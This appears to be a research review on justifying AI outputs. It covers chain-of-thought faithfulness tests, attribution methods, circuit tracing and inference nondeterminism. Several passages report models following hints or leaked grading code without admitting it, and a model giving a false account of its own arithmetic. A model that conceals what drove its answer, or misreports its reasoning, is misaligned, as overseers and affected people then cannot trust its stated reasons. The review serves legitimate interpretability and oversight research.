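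| Model | Reasoning acknowledges relying on the hint (judged by Claude Sonnet 4) | The same, by keywords and a panel of three models | Hint words in the reasoning but not the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 19.6% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 32.6% |

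None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained a hint word, but this doesn't necessarily mean the model was concealing the hints. The prompt had asked for one option, and most of the answers were a single letter, which leaves out all the reasoning. Some of the search words, such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", are also so common that they could easily appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning. Answers like the one about catheters, where the model substitutes a new argument for the one it used, are a more serious problem. Young found them while reading roughly 60 cases by hand, which is too few to tell how common they are.

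### What counts as admitting it?

The second and third columns of the table give different results for the same reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion study, found that the overall rate ranged from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent depending on the classifier. The gap was 43.4 points for the professor hint. The choice of classifier also changed the rankings, with Qwen3.5-27B placing seventh of the 12 models by one method and first by the other.

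Most of this comes from what each method counts. A keyword search counts any mention of the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning *depended* on it. If a model writes that a professor favours B, works through the options and settles on B, it has mentioned the hint, but we may not be able to tell from the text whether it relied on the hint, which is what we want to know.

*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, includes a case in which DeepSeek-R1 considers a mentally competent 87-year-old woman who refuses insulin. Leaked grading code indicates that the right answer is to seek a court-appointed guardian. The model's reasoning repeatedly returns to the view that she may refuse treatment and ends with that view, but its answer argues smoothly for a guardian, citing her isolation and how irreversible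 her decision is. Claude Opus 4.8 judged this faithful because the reasoning mentioned the code and the model's own view differed from the answer in the code. The older Claude 3 Opus judged it unfaithful because the reasoning had argued against following the code. I think either verdict is defensible, but nobody who read only the final answer could have guessed that the code played any part.

With Claude 3 Opus as the judge, DeepSeek-R1 scored close to the 39 per cent that Chen and colleagues reported. With Claude Opus 4.8, it scored far higher on the same transcripts. The published figure is therefore partly a fact about the judge. (Young's 74.8 per cent for the same model also reflects more explicit hints.)

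The replication covered thirty models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. All still followed hints, though less often when the hint was wrong. All were also more likely to acknowledge a wrong hint than a right one, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap arises because models can get a question right on a second try without the hint's help. Excluding questions that a model sometimes answered correctly on its own reduced the gap to 19 points. Models may mention wrong hints more often because those hints conflict with their own working and give them something to discuss. The GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints and rarely mentioned them. However, they and other recent closed models show users only a summary of their reasoning, which could omit a hint that the full reasoning mentioned.

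### Corrupting a step

Researchers use hint tests to look for influences on a model's answer that its written reasoning leaves out. To test whether the written reasoning affects the answer, they change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes too. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them and inserted mistakes into them. The answer depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others.

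Jia and Mu (2026) link this variation to difficulty in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. In the multiplication example, a model given 17 × 20 = 350 might carry on to 418, correct the mistake, or write 408 without mentioning it. The table gives the share of continuations in which the error led to a wrong answer.

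| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Academic knowledge (MMLU) | Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, errors spread more often on harder tasks. The tasks aren't fully comparable, because Jia and Mu corrupted numbers in school mathematics but statements in academic knowledge and hard reasoning. But when they corrupted only numbers, Gemma's rate still rose from 3.9 per cent on school mathematics to 64.5 per cent on hard multistep arithmetic. Within MMLU, where the format stays the same, it ranged from 7.5 per cent on high-school psychology to 53.7 per cent on global facts. Errors spread less often in the DeepSeek model, which had extra training in reasoning. On a random sample, human annotators found a rate of 24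 per cent for hard reasoning, compared with 44 per cent from the automatic scoring. They found 15 per cent for academic knowledge and zero for school mathematics, so the three kinds of task still ranked in the same order.

A low rate doesn't prove that the model ignores the text, because a model that notices a mistake must be using the text and will still get the right answer. Jia and Mu tried to separate such corrections from cases where the model ignored the corrupted step, but their estimate of the share of ignored steps ranged from 4 to 89 per cent depending on how they worded the judge's instructions. All three models are also small, and difficulty here is relative to the model. As models improve, they find more questions easy, and the written steps may matter less for those questions than they once did.

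Their experiment also tests only whether the text affects the answer. A false account of the model's internal work could pass perfectly if the model then relied on it.

### Comparing the text with the activations

Boppana and colleagues looked for a mismatch between what a model writes and what its activations already contain. They used three methods to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from an unfinished chain of thought. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to read the eventual answer from the activations. They also stopped the model and made it answer immediately. Finally, they showed the text so far to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether the text had reached an answer.

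On MMLU questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the reader reached similar accuracy only later in the text. On GPQA Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the reader's accuracy grew over the text, with zero meaning the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. The contrast between the benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA Diamond.

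They call the easy cases performative. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in one of them stayed above 90 per cent. Stopping the model whenever the probe reached 95 per cent confidence cut token use on MMLU by 68 per cent and kept 97 per cent of the accuracy. Much of that text therefore contributed little to the answers.

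"Performative" may be too strong a word. A probe shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the answer, but the model may still be working on the question. A careful doctor may strongly suspect a diagnosis as soon as the patient walks in and still consider the alternatives. Her notes would be an honest record of that check, and would mislead only if they implied that she had started with an open mind.

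Some of the text does track real uncertainty. In another MMLU question, about printing in Python, the probe first predicted an answer that was right for an older version of the language. Its prediction changed when the text reached the difference between versions. Steps in which the model reconsidered, backtracked or suddenly realised something were about twice as common in responses where the probe wasn't confident throughout as in those where it was (0.045 against 0.020 per step). Such steps are a useful signal of uncertainty, but a reader can't conclude from "wait, let me reconsider" that the answer was ever in doubt.

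### Can a reader tell which steps mattered?

Even if some steps shaped the answer, a reader would have to recognise them. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step by stopping the model before and after it and letting the model finish 50 times from each point:

importance of a step = P(same final answer, starting after the step) − P(same final answer, starting before it)

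They give the example of two similar steps from one geometry solution, both of which suggest there may be an error. The first left the probability of the final answer unchanged. The second uncovered a wrong sign in a point's coordinates and raised that probability from about 52 to about 94 per cent.

Only 1.8 per cent of the steps that Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, wrote on the main set of mathematics problems clearly changed the probability by more than ten points. Du and colleagues asked larger models to find these steps from the text alone. Guessing would score about 0.02, and random variation in the measurements limits the achievable score to around 0.6. The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of that limit. Judges with special training reached 0.28 to 0.30 when the solution ended in a wrong answer, but only 0.065 to 0.10 when it ended in a correct one.

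This measure can make a necessary step look unnecessary. Someone who is good at long multiplication is nearly certain to get the right result before she writes anything, so no single line changes the probability much, yet she couldn't do it without the lines. Du and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give a similar example from logic. Their results are therefore weak evidence that most steps do nothing, but good evidence that readers can't find the turning points in a correct solution. An officer who thinks the sentence about two defaults was decisive may be picking the sentence that would have decided the matter for her.

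### Incomplete, but still informative

Several replies argue that these tests set too high a standard for the text. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) attributes part of the apparent unfaithfulness to incompleteness, since a text can omit one cause and still describe the others accurately. *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that models leave out a hint's influence because sentences in a chain of thought usually help the model reach the answer, and admitting that influence may not. It also argues that unfaithful chains are often more than rationalisations after the fact, and that the hidden information may nudge the reasoning as it proceeds.

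I find this plausible, but it doesn't make the text a better justification. Suppose the applicant's postcode slightly biases the model against her at every ambiguous point in her file. It treats a gap in her employment as a warning sign, a late payment as a habit and a pay rise as temporary. Each step does contribute to the refusal and could be defended on its own, but the argument as a whole is skewed towards refusal by her postcode, which doesn't appear in the text.

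The most detailed reply comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). METR first questions how earlier tests decided that a model had used a hint. Without any hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 52 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions wrong on one attempt and got 16 of those right on another. Some of the corrected answers that earlier tests attributed to an unacknowledged hint may therefore have changed by chance.

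METR therefore replaced multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems that the models had failed ten times out of ten and whose answers they could hardly guess. It tested three models with 131 clues, ranging from a plain statement of the answer to small puzzles that the models couldn't solve without writing. It also relaxed the standard of faithfulness, counting a text as faithful if it either acknowledged the clue or showed every major step from the clue to the answer. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a model might write that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2 and then add 7 to get 23. This meets the standard because it shows how the model combined the numbers, even though it is false about where they came from. Among 21,272 runs in which a model needed to write to use the clue, METR found only three that plausibly failed this standard.

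METR then gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It flagged 99.3 per cent of the runs that had used a clue and cleared 96.2 per cent of those that hadn't. At these rates, if one answer in 100 relied on a clue, only about a fifth of the flagged answers would have relied on one, but so would fewer than one in 10,000 of the cleared answers. On these problems, a chain of thought that appears to work out the answer is therefore strong evidence that the model worked it out without a clue.

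The bank can't rely on these figures, because METR chose problems that were too hard for the models, so a correct answer without a proper solution revealed that the model had used the clue. A refusal doesn't reveal its cause in this way, because a model can write a reasonable paragraph for or against most borderline applicants. METR also concedes that simple influences may leave no sign in the text, such as when a model considers a protected characteristic while reviewing a résumé. Similarly, a model can count a loan applicant's ethnicity or postcode against her without any planning or intermediate results, so it doesn't need to write this down.

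The officer can still use the text to find claims to check against the file, and a false one is a good reason to reopen the case. To find out whether the postcode made a difference, she would do better to change it and rerun the model several times, since its answers vary. If the recommendation changes, she has learned that the postcode mattered, which she might never have learned from the written reasons, though she still doesn't know how the model got from the postcode to the refusal.

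## Can researchers recover the real path from inside the network?

Changing the postcode and rerunning the model can show whether the postcode affected one refusal. Attribution methods extend this idea to every fact in a file and give each one a share of the score. SHAP, one such method, produced the sum in the loan example, where the applicant's two defaults added 0.3 to her score.

The arithmetic comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how players who win a sum together could divide it according to what each contributed. Here the players are facts. An analyst reveals some of them to the network, fills in the hidden ones with values from other applicants, and averages the resulting scores. Suppose she gets these results:

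| Facts revealed | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.4 |
| Low income | 0.5 |
| Defaults | 0.6 |
| Stable job | 0.3 |
| Low income and defaults | 0.9 |
| Low income and stable job | 0.4 |
| Defaults and stable job | 0.5 |
| All three | 0.8 |

If she reveals the defaults first, the score rises by 0.2, from 0.4 to 0.6. If she reveals them just after the low income, it rises by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.9, because in this network the two together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. She can reveal the three facts in six orders. The defaults add 0.2 in the three orders where they come before the low income and 0.4 in the other three, so their Shapley value is the average, 0.3. The same procedure gives 0.2 for income and −0.1 for the job.

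The sum doesn't show the interaction. It suggests that hiding the defaults would lower the score to 0.5, but the table gives a score of 0.4. The number of combinations also doubles with every extra fact and passes a billion at 30 facts, so for a large network SHAP has to estimate the averages from a sample.

More worryingly, the shares depend on how the analyst fills in the hidden facts. Suppose the network uses income and ignores postcode, but everyone in the applicant's postcode has a low income. If the analyst draws hidden incomes from all applicants, revealing the postcode changes nothing, so its share is zero. If she draws them from people in the same postcode, revealing the postcode raises the score as much as revealing the income would, so the two facts split the credit equally. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar confusion in criminal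 justice, where an explanation suggested that a model depended on race when it probably depended on age, which was correlated with race in the data.

Even a correct attribution can mislead. Suppose the bank measures debt trouble with an index that also rises with age, though age has nothing to do with repayment. A good network will subtract the effect of age from the index. An attribution method will then correctly show that age lowers the risk scores of older applicants. A regulator might conclude that the bank favours them, when the network is only correcting the index. Afroogh and colleagues use age in a loan model as their example of such a "suppressor variable".

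### Checks that some methods failed

For images, attribution methods score each pixel and display the scores as a heat map, called a saliency map. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several of these methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones. If a map reflected what the network had learned, this should have changed it drastically. Some maps did change, including those based on plain gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. But the maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed. They had looked convincing because they picked out the outlines of objects, as an edge detector would, and those outlines are in the picture regardless of what the network has learned.

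Newer tools can fail in the same way. Sparse autoencoders split a network's activations into separate features. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues applied them to transformers with random weights and still found features that people could interpret. Even in a random network, a word in the input produces a distinctive pattern of activations, and a feature that detects this pattern will get a sensible label. A sensible label is therefore poor evidence that the network uses the feature. To show that it does, researchers have to change the feature and see what happens to the output.

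### From features to a circuit

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a network's internal parts compute and how they combine. Barez, Wu and colleagues describe a simple case in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" later appears again, a language model should predict "Sally". In small transformers that have only attention heads, one head adds to each position some information about the word before it, so the position of "Sally" also carries "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", a head in the next layer matches the current word to the information at that position and raises the score of "Sally" as the next word. These two kinds of head form a circuit, and when researchers switch off the second kind, the model gets worse at using earlier text.

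Larger models are harder to trace because their neurons mix many concepts, so researchers first need better units of analysis. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method a team at Anthropic developed for this.

Researchers first train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the original network's layers of ordinary neurons. Training penalises the transcoder for differing from the original's outputs and for using many of its units, called features, at once. The transcoder has far more features than the original has neurons, but only about a hundred are active on a typical token. Researchers label a feature, for example as "number ending in 6", by looking at the texts that activate it. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features.

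Next they link the features that are active on a particular prompt. They hold the model's attention patterns fixed, which turns the input to each feature into a sum. A feature with an activation of 3 and a connection of weight 0.5 contributes 1.5 to the feature at the other end. A short prompt can produce millions of links, so a program removes the weak ones. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

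The resulting diagram, an attribution graph, describes the imitation. To test whether it also describes the original model, the team changes the features' activity there and checks whether the effects match the graph.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The team's clearest example is the prompt "36+59=", which the model completes with 95. The graph shows several parallel paths. One leads from features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to a feature for sums near 92. Another leads from a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" to one for sums ending in 5. These combine with a third path of intermediate precision to give 95.

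The features for pairs of numbers are there for a reason. A unit of this kind adds up its inputs and switches on if the total is above zero. If *f*(*x*, *y*) is the total for the sum *x* + *y*, it has one part that depends on *x* and another that depends on *y*, so

*f*(1, 4) + *f*(2, 3) = *f*(1, 3) + *f*(2, 4)

Suppose a unit switches on when its input is positive, and each number adds a fixed amount to that input. If the unit switches on for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its inputs for those two pairs have a positive total. Its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same total, so at least one of them must be positive too. The unit therefore also switches on for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. No unit can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, so the model needs a step in between.

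To test the graph, the team reversed the activity of chosen features. Reversing "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate of size mostly intact. The model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the rough-size features disrupted the estimate but not the last-digit path. These results are good evidence for two separate paths, but they don't confirm every detail. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, when by the same logic it should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2.

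In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked the model how it had got 95. It described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same parallel paths as before. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do addition by a separate process.

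The model's account is a false description of how it got the answer, but it is still a good argument that 36 + 59 is 95. The traced mechanism supports the answer in a different way. Treated as an algorithm, it picks the number ending in 5 that is nearest to an estimate of 92. This works as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. An estimate of 89 would give 85. A long list of correct sums would show that the model usually adds well, but knowing the mechanism can help researchers decide which kind of mistake to test for.

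The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in a list of academic references, where the model had to supply the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. When the team replaced that feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model's record on ordinary sums is therefore some evidence of how well it will predict dates in references, which nobody would have guessed from the text alone.

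### A quarter of prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and they say even in these examples they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Models often mix reasoning with recall. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, which led to Austin. When the team replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which showed that it was using the intermediate step. But the graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was both reasoning and remembering.

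A trained researcher can usually understand the overall structure of a graph that works within an hour or two, and the interventions take additional time. Much of the work in 2026 has tried to reduce this labour or extend the method. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models for the labelling and grouping, though it tests this on one model and 15 reference graphs. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides software for training transcoders and building graphs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapts the method to models that take images as well as text, but still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

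This evidence doesn't show that the figure of a quarter holds for today's leading models. They are far more capable than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and many write thousands of tokens before answering, while an attribution graph usually explains a single token. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still say that methods for explaining models have lagged behind the models' abilities, and warn that the gap could widen.

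### The imitation and the original

A graph can be wrong about the original model if the imitation reaches the same outputs in another way. Often it doesn't even reach the same outputs. Ameisen and colleagues ran their largest imitation of a small 18-layer model on its own, and it chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. (They used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, so agreement on easy text is probably higher.)

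For each prompt, the researchers therefore add whatever corrections make the imitation's activations equal to the original's. This match isn't evidence that the two work alike, because the corrections would make any imitation match. Nobody can interpret the corrections, either. In one test, the team scrambled a request for password-stealing software, and the model refused it. Almost every node on the scrambled words was a correction, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal.

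Disturbing both models in the same way is a better test. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences then grew with every layer, so short stretches of a graph are more trustworthy than long chains.

The imitation may also skip steps. On a prompt about Copenhagen, an imitation with separate features for each layer showed a chain of seven steps, all through Copenhagen features. The team's preferred type, whose features can write to all later layers at once, reduced the chain to features in the first layer. That graph is much easier to read, but it misdescribes the original network if the network builds up the signal layer by layer. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which uses edited facts to locate knowledge in attribution graphs, cites an argument by Georg Lange and colleagues that training favors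 unfaithful circuits in this type of transcoder.

The method's largest gap is in explaining attention. It holds attention patterns fixed, so it can show that information moved between two words but not why. On the Aunt Sally text, the graph shows that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" had appeared earlier, but omits the step that matched one "Aunt" to the other. Older methods had already found that step in small models. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

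### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

Better imitations would not solve every problem, because several explanations may fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could try every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed the function perfectly on their own. They then looked for consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found about 536 per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

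One reading might have a neuron for "at least one input is 1" and another for "both inputs are 1", with the output requiring the first to be true and the second to be false. Another reading might have a neuron for "only the first input is 1" and another for "only the second input is 1". Both readings give the right answers, but they get there by different steps.

Interventions did not show which algorithm the network used. The team took two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that could implement them. They copied activations from the run on one input into the run on another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 different placements between them. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one.

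Language models may have fewer competing explanations than small networks do, because they have to do vastly more with their weights. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. They think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show that it does.

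Another reply is that the tests were too easy. A group of neurons may be able to compute the function alone without being what the whole network relies on. Barez and colleagues recommend measuring both sides of this:

necessity = 1 − (performance without the circuit ÷ normal performance)

sufficiency = performance with only the circuit ÷ normal performance

Suppose a network answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, 88 with a certain circuit removed, and 85 with only that circuit active. The circuit's sufficiency is 0.94 (85/90), but its necessity is only 0.02 (2/90), because another path takes over when the circuit is removed. Stricter tests would rule out many of the 45,000 interpretations, but they can't always narrow them to one, because a network may have two working paths.

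Méloux and colleagues also consider a more relaxed view, on which an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour and help people control it. Physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities and predict the same motions. This view seems mostly right for justification. If every circuit that passes the tests depends on the name of the broker who sent the application, the bank has good reason to distrust its network, even if it can't tell which circuit is the real one. If only some of them do, the bank can't tell whether the network relies on the broker's name.

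The bank would also need to know that a slightly different search would find the same circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones, or paraphrasing the prompts, can produce a substantially different circuit. An auditor should repeat the search with new wording and examples, and rely only on the parts of the circuit that keep appearing.

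### Neurons as reasons

A circuit shows what caused a network's output, but someone who asks for a justification wants reasons to accept that output. In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) try to connect causes and reasons by treating each neuron as a reason for or against propositions such as "this applicant will default".

They choose a set of cases and record the neuron's activation on each. This list of numbers is the neuron's reasons vector. To see what the neuron supports, they start with a probability for each case, multiply it by e raised to the neuron's activation on that case, and rescale the results to add up to 1. The strength of the reason is half the logarithm of the change in the odds:

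strength = ½ log(new odds ÷ old odds)

For example, suppose four past borrowers are equally likely, and the neuron's activations are 2 and 1 for the two who defaulted and 0 and −1 for the two who repaid. The odds of default start at 1. Weighting each borrower by e raised to the neuron's activation changes the odds to (e² + e) ÷ (1 + e⁻¹) = e², or about 7.4. The neuron is therefore a reason of strength 1 for default. A negative strength would make it a reason against default. One neuron can support several propositions to different degrees, so the method doesn't need each neuron to have a single meaning. It also doesn't require a second network.

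Hornischer and Leitgeb ran an intervention test on a small language model that classified film reviews. They found the five units that most strongly supported "positive". When they pushed these far in the opposite direction and set the five strongest opposing units to their averages, 97.9 per cent of the correct "positive" answers flipped. This shows that the units can control the answer, but it shows less about how the model reached that answer, because the intervention took place in the last layer, just before the output, and the push was several times the units' normal activity.

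Their most useful contribution is to ask whether an interpretation is correct as well as faithful, meaning that the structure it describes matches the world. A justification needs both, but their test of correctness is rather weak. They check whether inputs with the same label produce similar activations, as images of the same digit do in a late layer of their digit classifier. The bank's network from the shortcut example would pass this test on the old files. Nearly all the defaulters came through one broker, so a network that used only the broker's identity would produce similar activations for nearly all of them.

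The strength of a reason has the same weakness. Suppose a neuron activates at 1 for the broker's customers and −1 for everybody else. If 98 per cent of defaulters and 2 per cent of the others came through the broker, the neuron is a reason of strength 0.93 for default. If the broker later serves the same share of both groups, the strength falls to zero, though the network hasn't changed. The numbers measure how well the neuron tracks defaults in the chosen cases. Whether it should count as a reason depends on whether those cases resemble the next applicant.

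### What a verified circuit would justify

Suppose the bank overcomes all these difficulties and shows that the applicant's 0.8 came from a circuit that reads her payment history. It would then know how the score arose, but not whether people with such histories usually default, because that is a fact about borrowers that no study of the network can establish. Afroogh and colleagues make this point central to their critique of explainable AI, the field that tries to make opaque models understandable to their users. They say that its methods by default explain the model and not the world, but that the words "explanation" and "reason" can mislead people into thinking otherwise.

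Afroogh and colleagues go further and call the field paradoxical, because no explanation of a complex model can be both faithful and simple enough for users. They would rather have experts verify and certify a system's outputs. Part of the dilemma comes from their definitions, under which a model with a completely faithful explanation no longer counts as a black box, but it is real for anyone who wants a complete explanation. A partial explanation can be both simple and true. For example, "The model worked out the last digit separately" leaves out nearly everything about how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds, yet anyone can understand it and the interventions support it. Afroogh and colleagues still want research on models' internals to continue, as long as nobody presents the results as explanations of the world.

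A verified circuit can still help justify an output when people combine it with independent knowledge. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. The graph ran through features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned. When the team suppressed these features, the model suggested a symptom of gallbladder disease instead. Doctors know independently that pre-eclampsia can disturb vision, so the steps in the circuit were medically sound as well as real. In another of the team's cases, the model sensibly recommended asking about chest pain, but the graph didn't make clear whether the model had weighed the possible diagnoses against each other.

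The bank can't tell from a test score on the old files whether the network relies on payment history or on the broker's name. A circuit could show which one it uses, and therefore whether the old record still applies once the broker's customers have changed.

Exposing a shortcut in this way requires specialists who can intervene in the network, and showing explanations to users is no substitute. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. A biased AI system lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points even when it came with explanations, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias.

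Finding a shortcut is also much stronger evidence than failing to find one. Suppose one network in five relies on a serious shortcut, and tracing reveals such a shortcut a quarter of the time, with no false alarms. If an auditor finds a shortcut, the bank can be sure it is there, but if she finds nothing, the chance that the network has one falls only from 20 to about 16 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues similarly say that when their method is used to check models for dangerous behaviour, a clean result should change our minds very little, because there is a significant chance that the method missed the problem.

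## What would it take to reproduce and verify a single output?

A loan officer who changes an applicant's postcode and reruns a language model learns little from a different answer if the answer might have changed anyway. Some of this variation is deliberate. A program uses the model's scores, called logits, to pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't.

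### Sums that depend on their order

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. It rounds 1000 + 4 to 1000, and adding another 4 still gives 1000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010. Real formats keep more digits but behave in the same way. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gives 0.1. (1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros.)

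A language model adds up thousands of products for each neuron, and adding them in a different order can change the last digits of its logits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed in September 2025 that kernels, the programs that language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), usually combine their partial sums in a fixed order. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave identical bits. The common assumption that the order varies with which GPU core finishes first is therefore mostly wrong.

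The main cause is batching. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch keeps changing. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a kernel that adds four numbers for each request. With one request in the batch, the kernel splits the sum between two processors and computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). With four requests, the processors have enough work without splitting each sum, so a single processor adds each request's numbers from left to right, as ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*. An applicant's answer can therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at the time.

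Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight that he was born in "New York City". Both are true, but each token depends on the ones before it, so one difference leads to others. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath et al., 2026) compared outputs produced with and without batching and found that hundreds of tokens often matched before the first difference, but very few consecutive tokens matched after it.

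### The price of determinism

To fix this, the lab wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical. This makes the output deterministic, meaning that the same machine and settings give the same result every time.

Making outputs reproducible slows the model down. In a separate test on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds normally and 55 seconds with the new kernels, or 42 after some improvement. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reported an average slowdown of 34 per cent for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, compared with about 62 per cent for the lab's version. (*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) says the 1,000 Feynman completions also came from the smaller model, but the lab's own page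 names the larger one.)

Later measurements found larger slowdowns. Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests at once in SGLang, and switching on deterministic mode for the one request that needed it cut total output from 931 to about 415 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues found that the equivalent mode in vLLM, another such program, reduced output by up to 74 per cent on larger models. These figures come from different models and loads, so they don't show that the slowdown has grown over time.

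Both teams propose faster methods. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone and then pad every batch to the same size, so the fast kernels always split their sums in the same way. This raised throughput by 15 to 324 per cent over vLLM's deterministic mode, though padding wastes most of the computation when few people are using the server. Gond and colleagues generate tokens quickly, recheck them in windows of a fixed size, and return to the last matching token if the results differ. More than half of requests needed no such correction. A bank could use this method for loan decisions and run the rest of its traffic at full speed.

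A mode that a vendor labels deterministic may not satisfy an auditor. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) define inference as deterministic if, for a fixed model and set-up, the same prompt and the same starting state of the random-number generator always give bit-for-bit identical logits. They tested four deterministic configurations of vLLM and SGLang. Three of the four matched in every comparison when running Llama 3.1 8B, but none did when running Gemma 3 4B.

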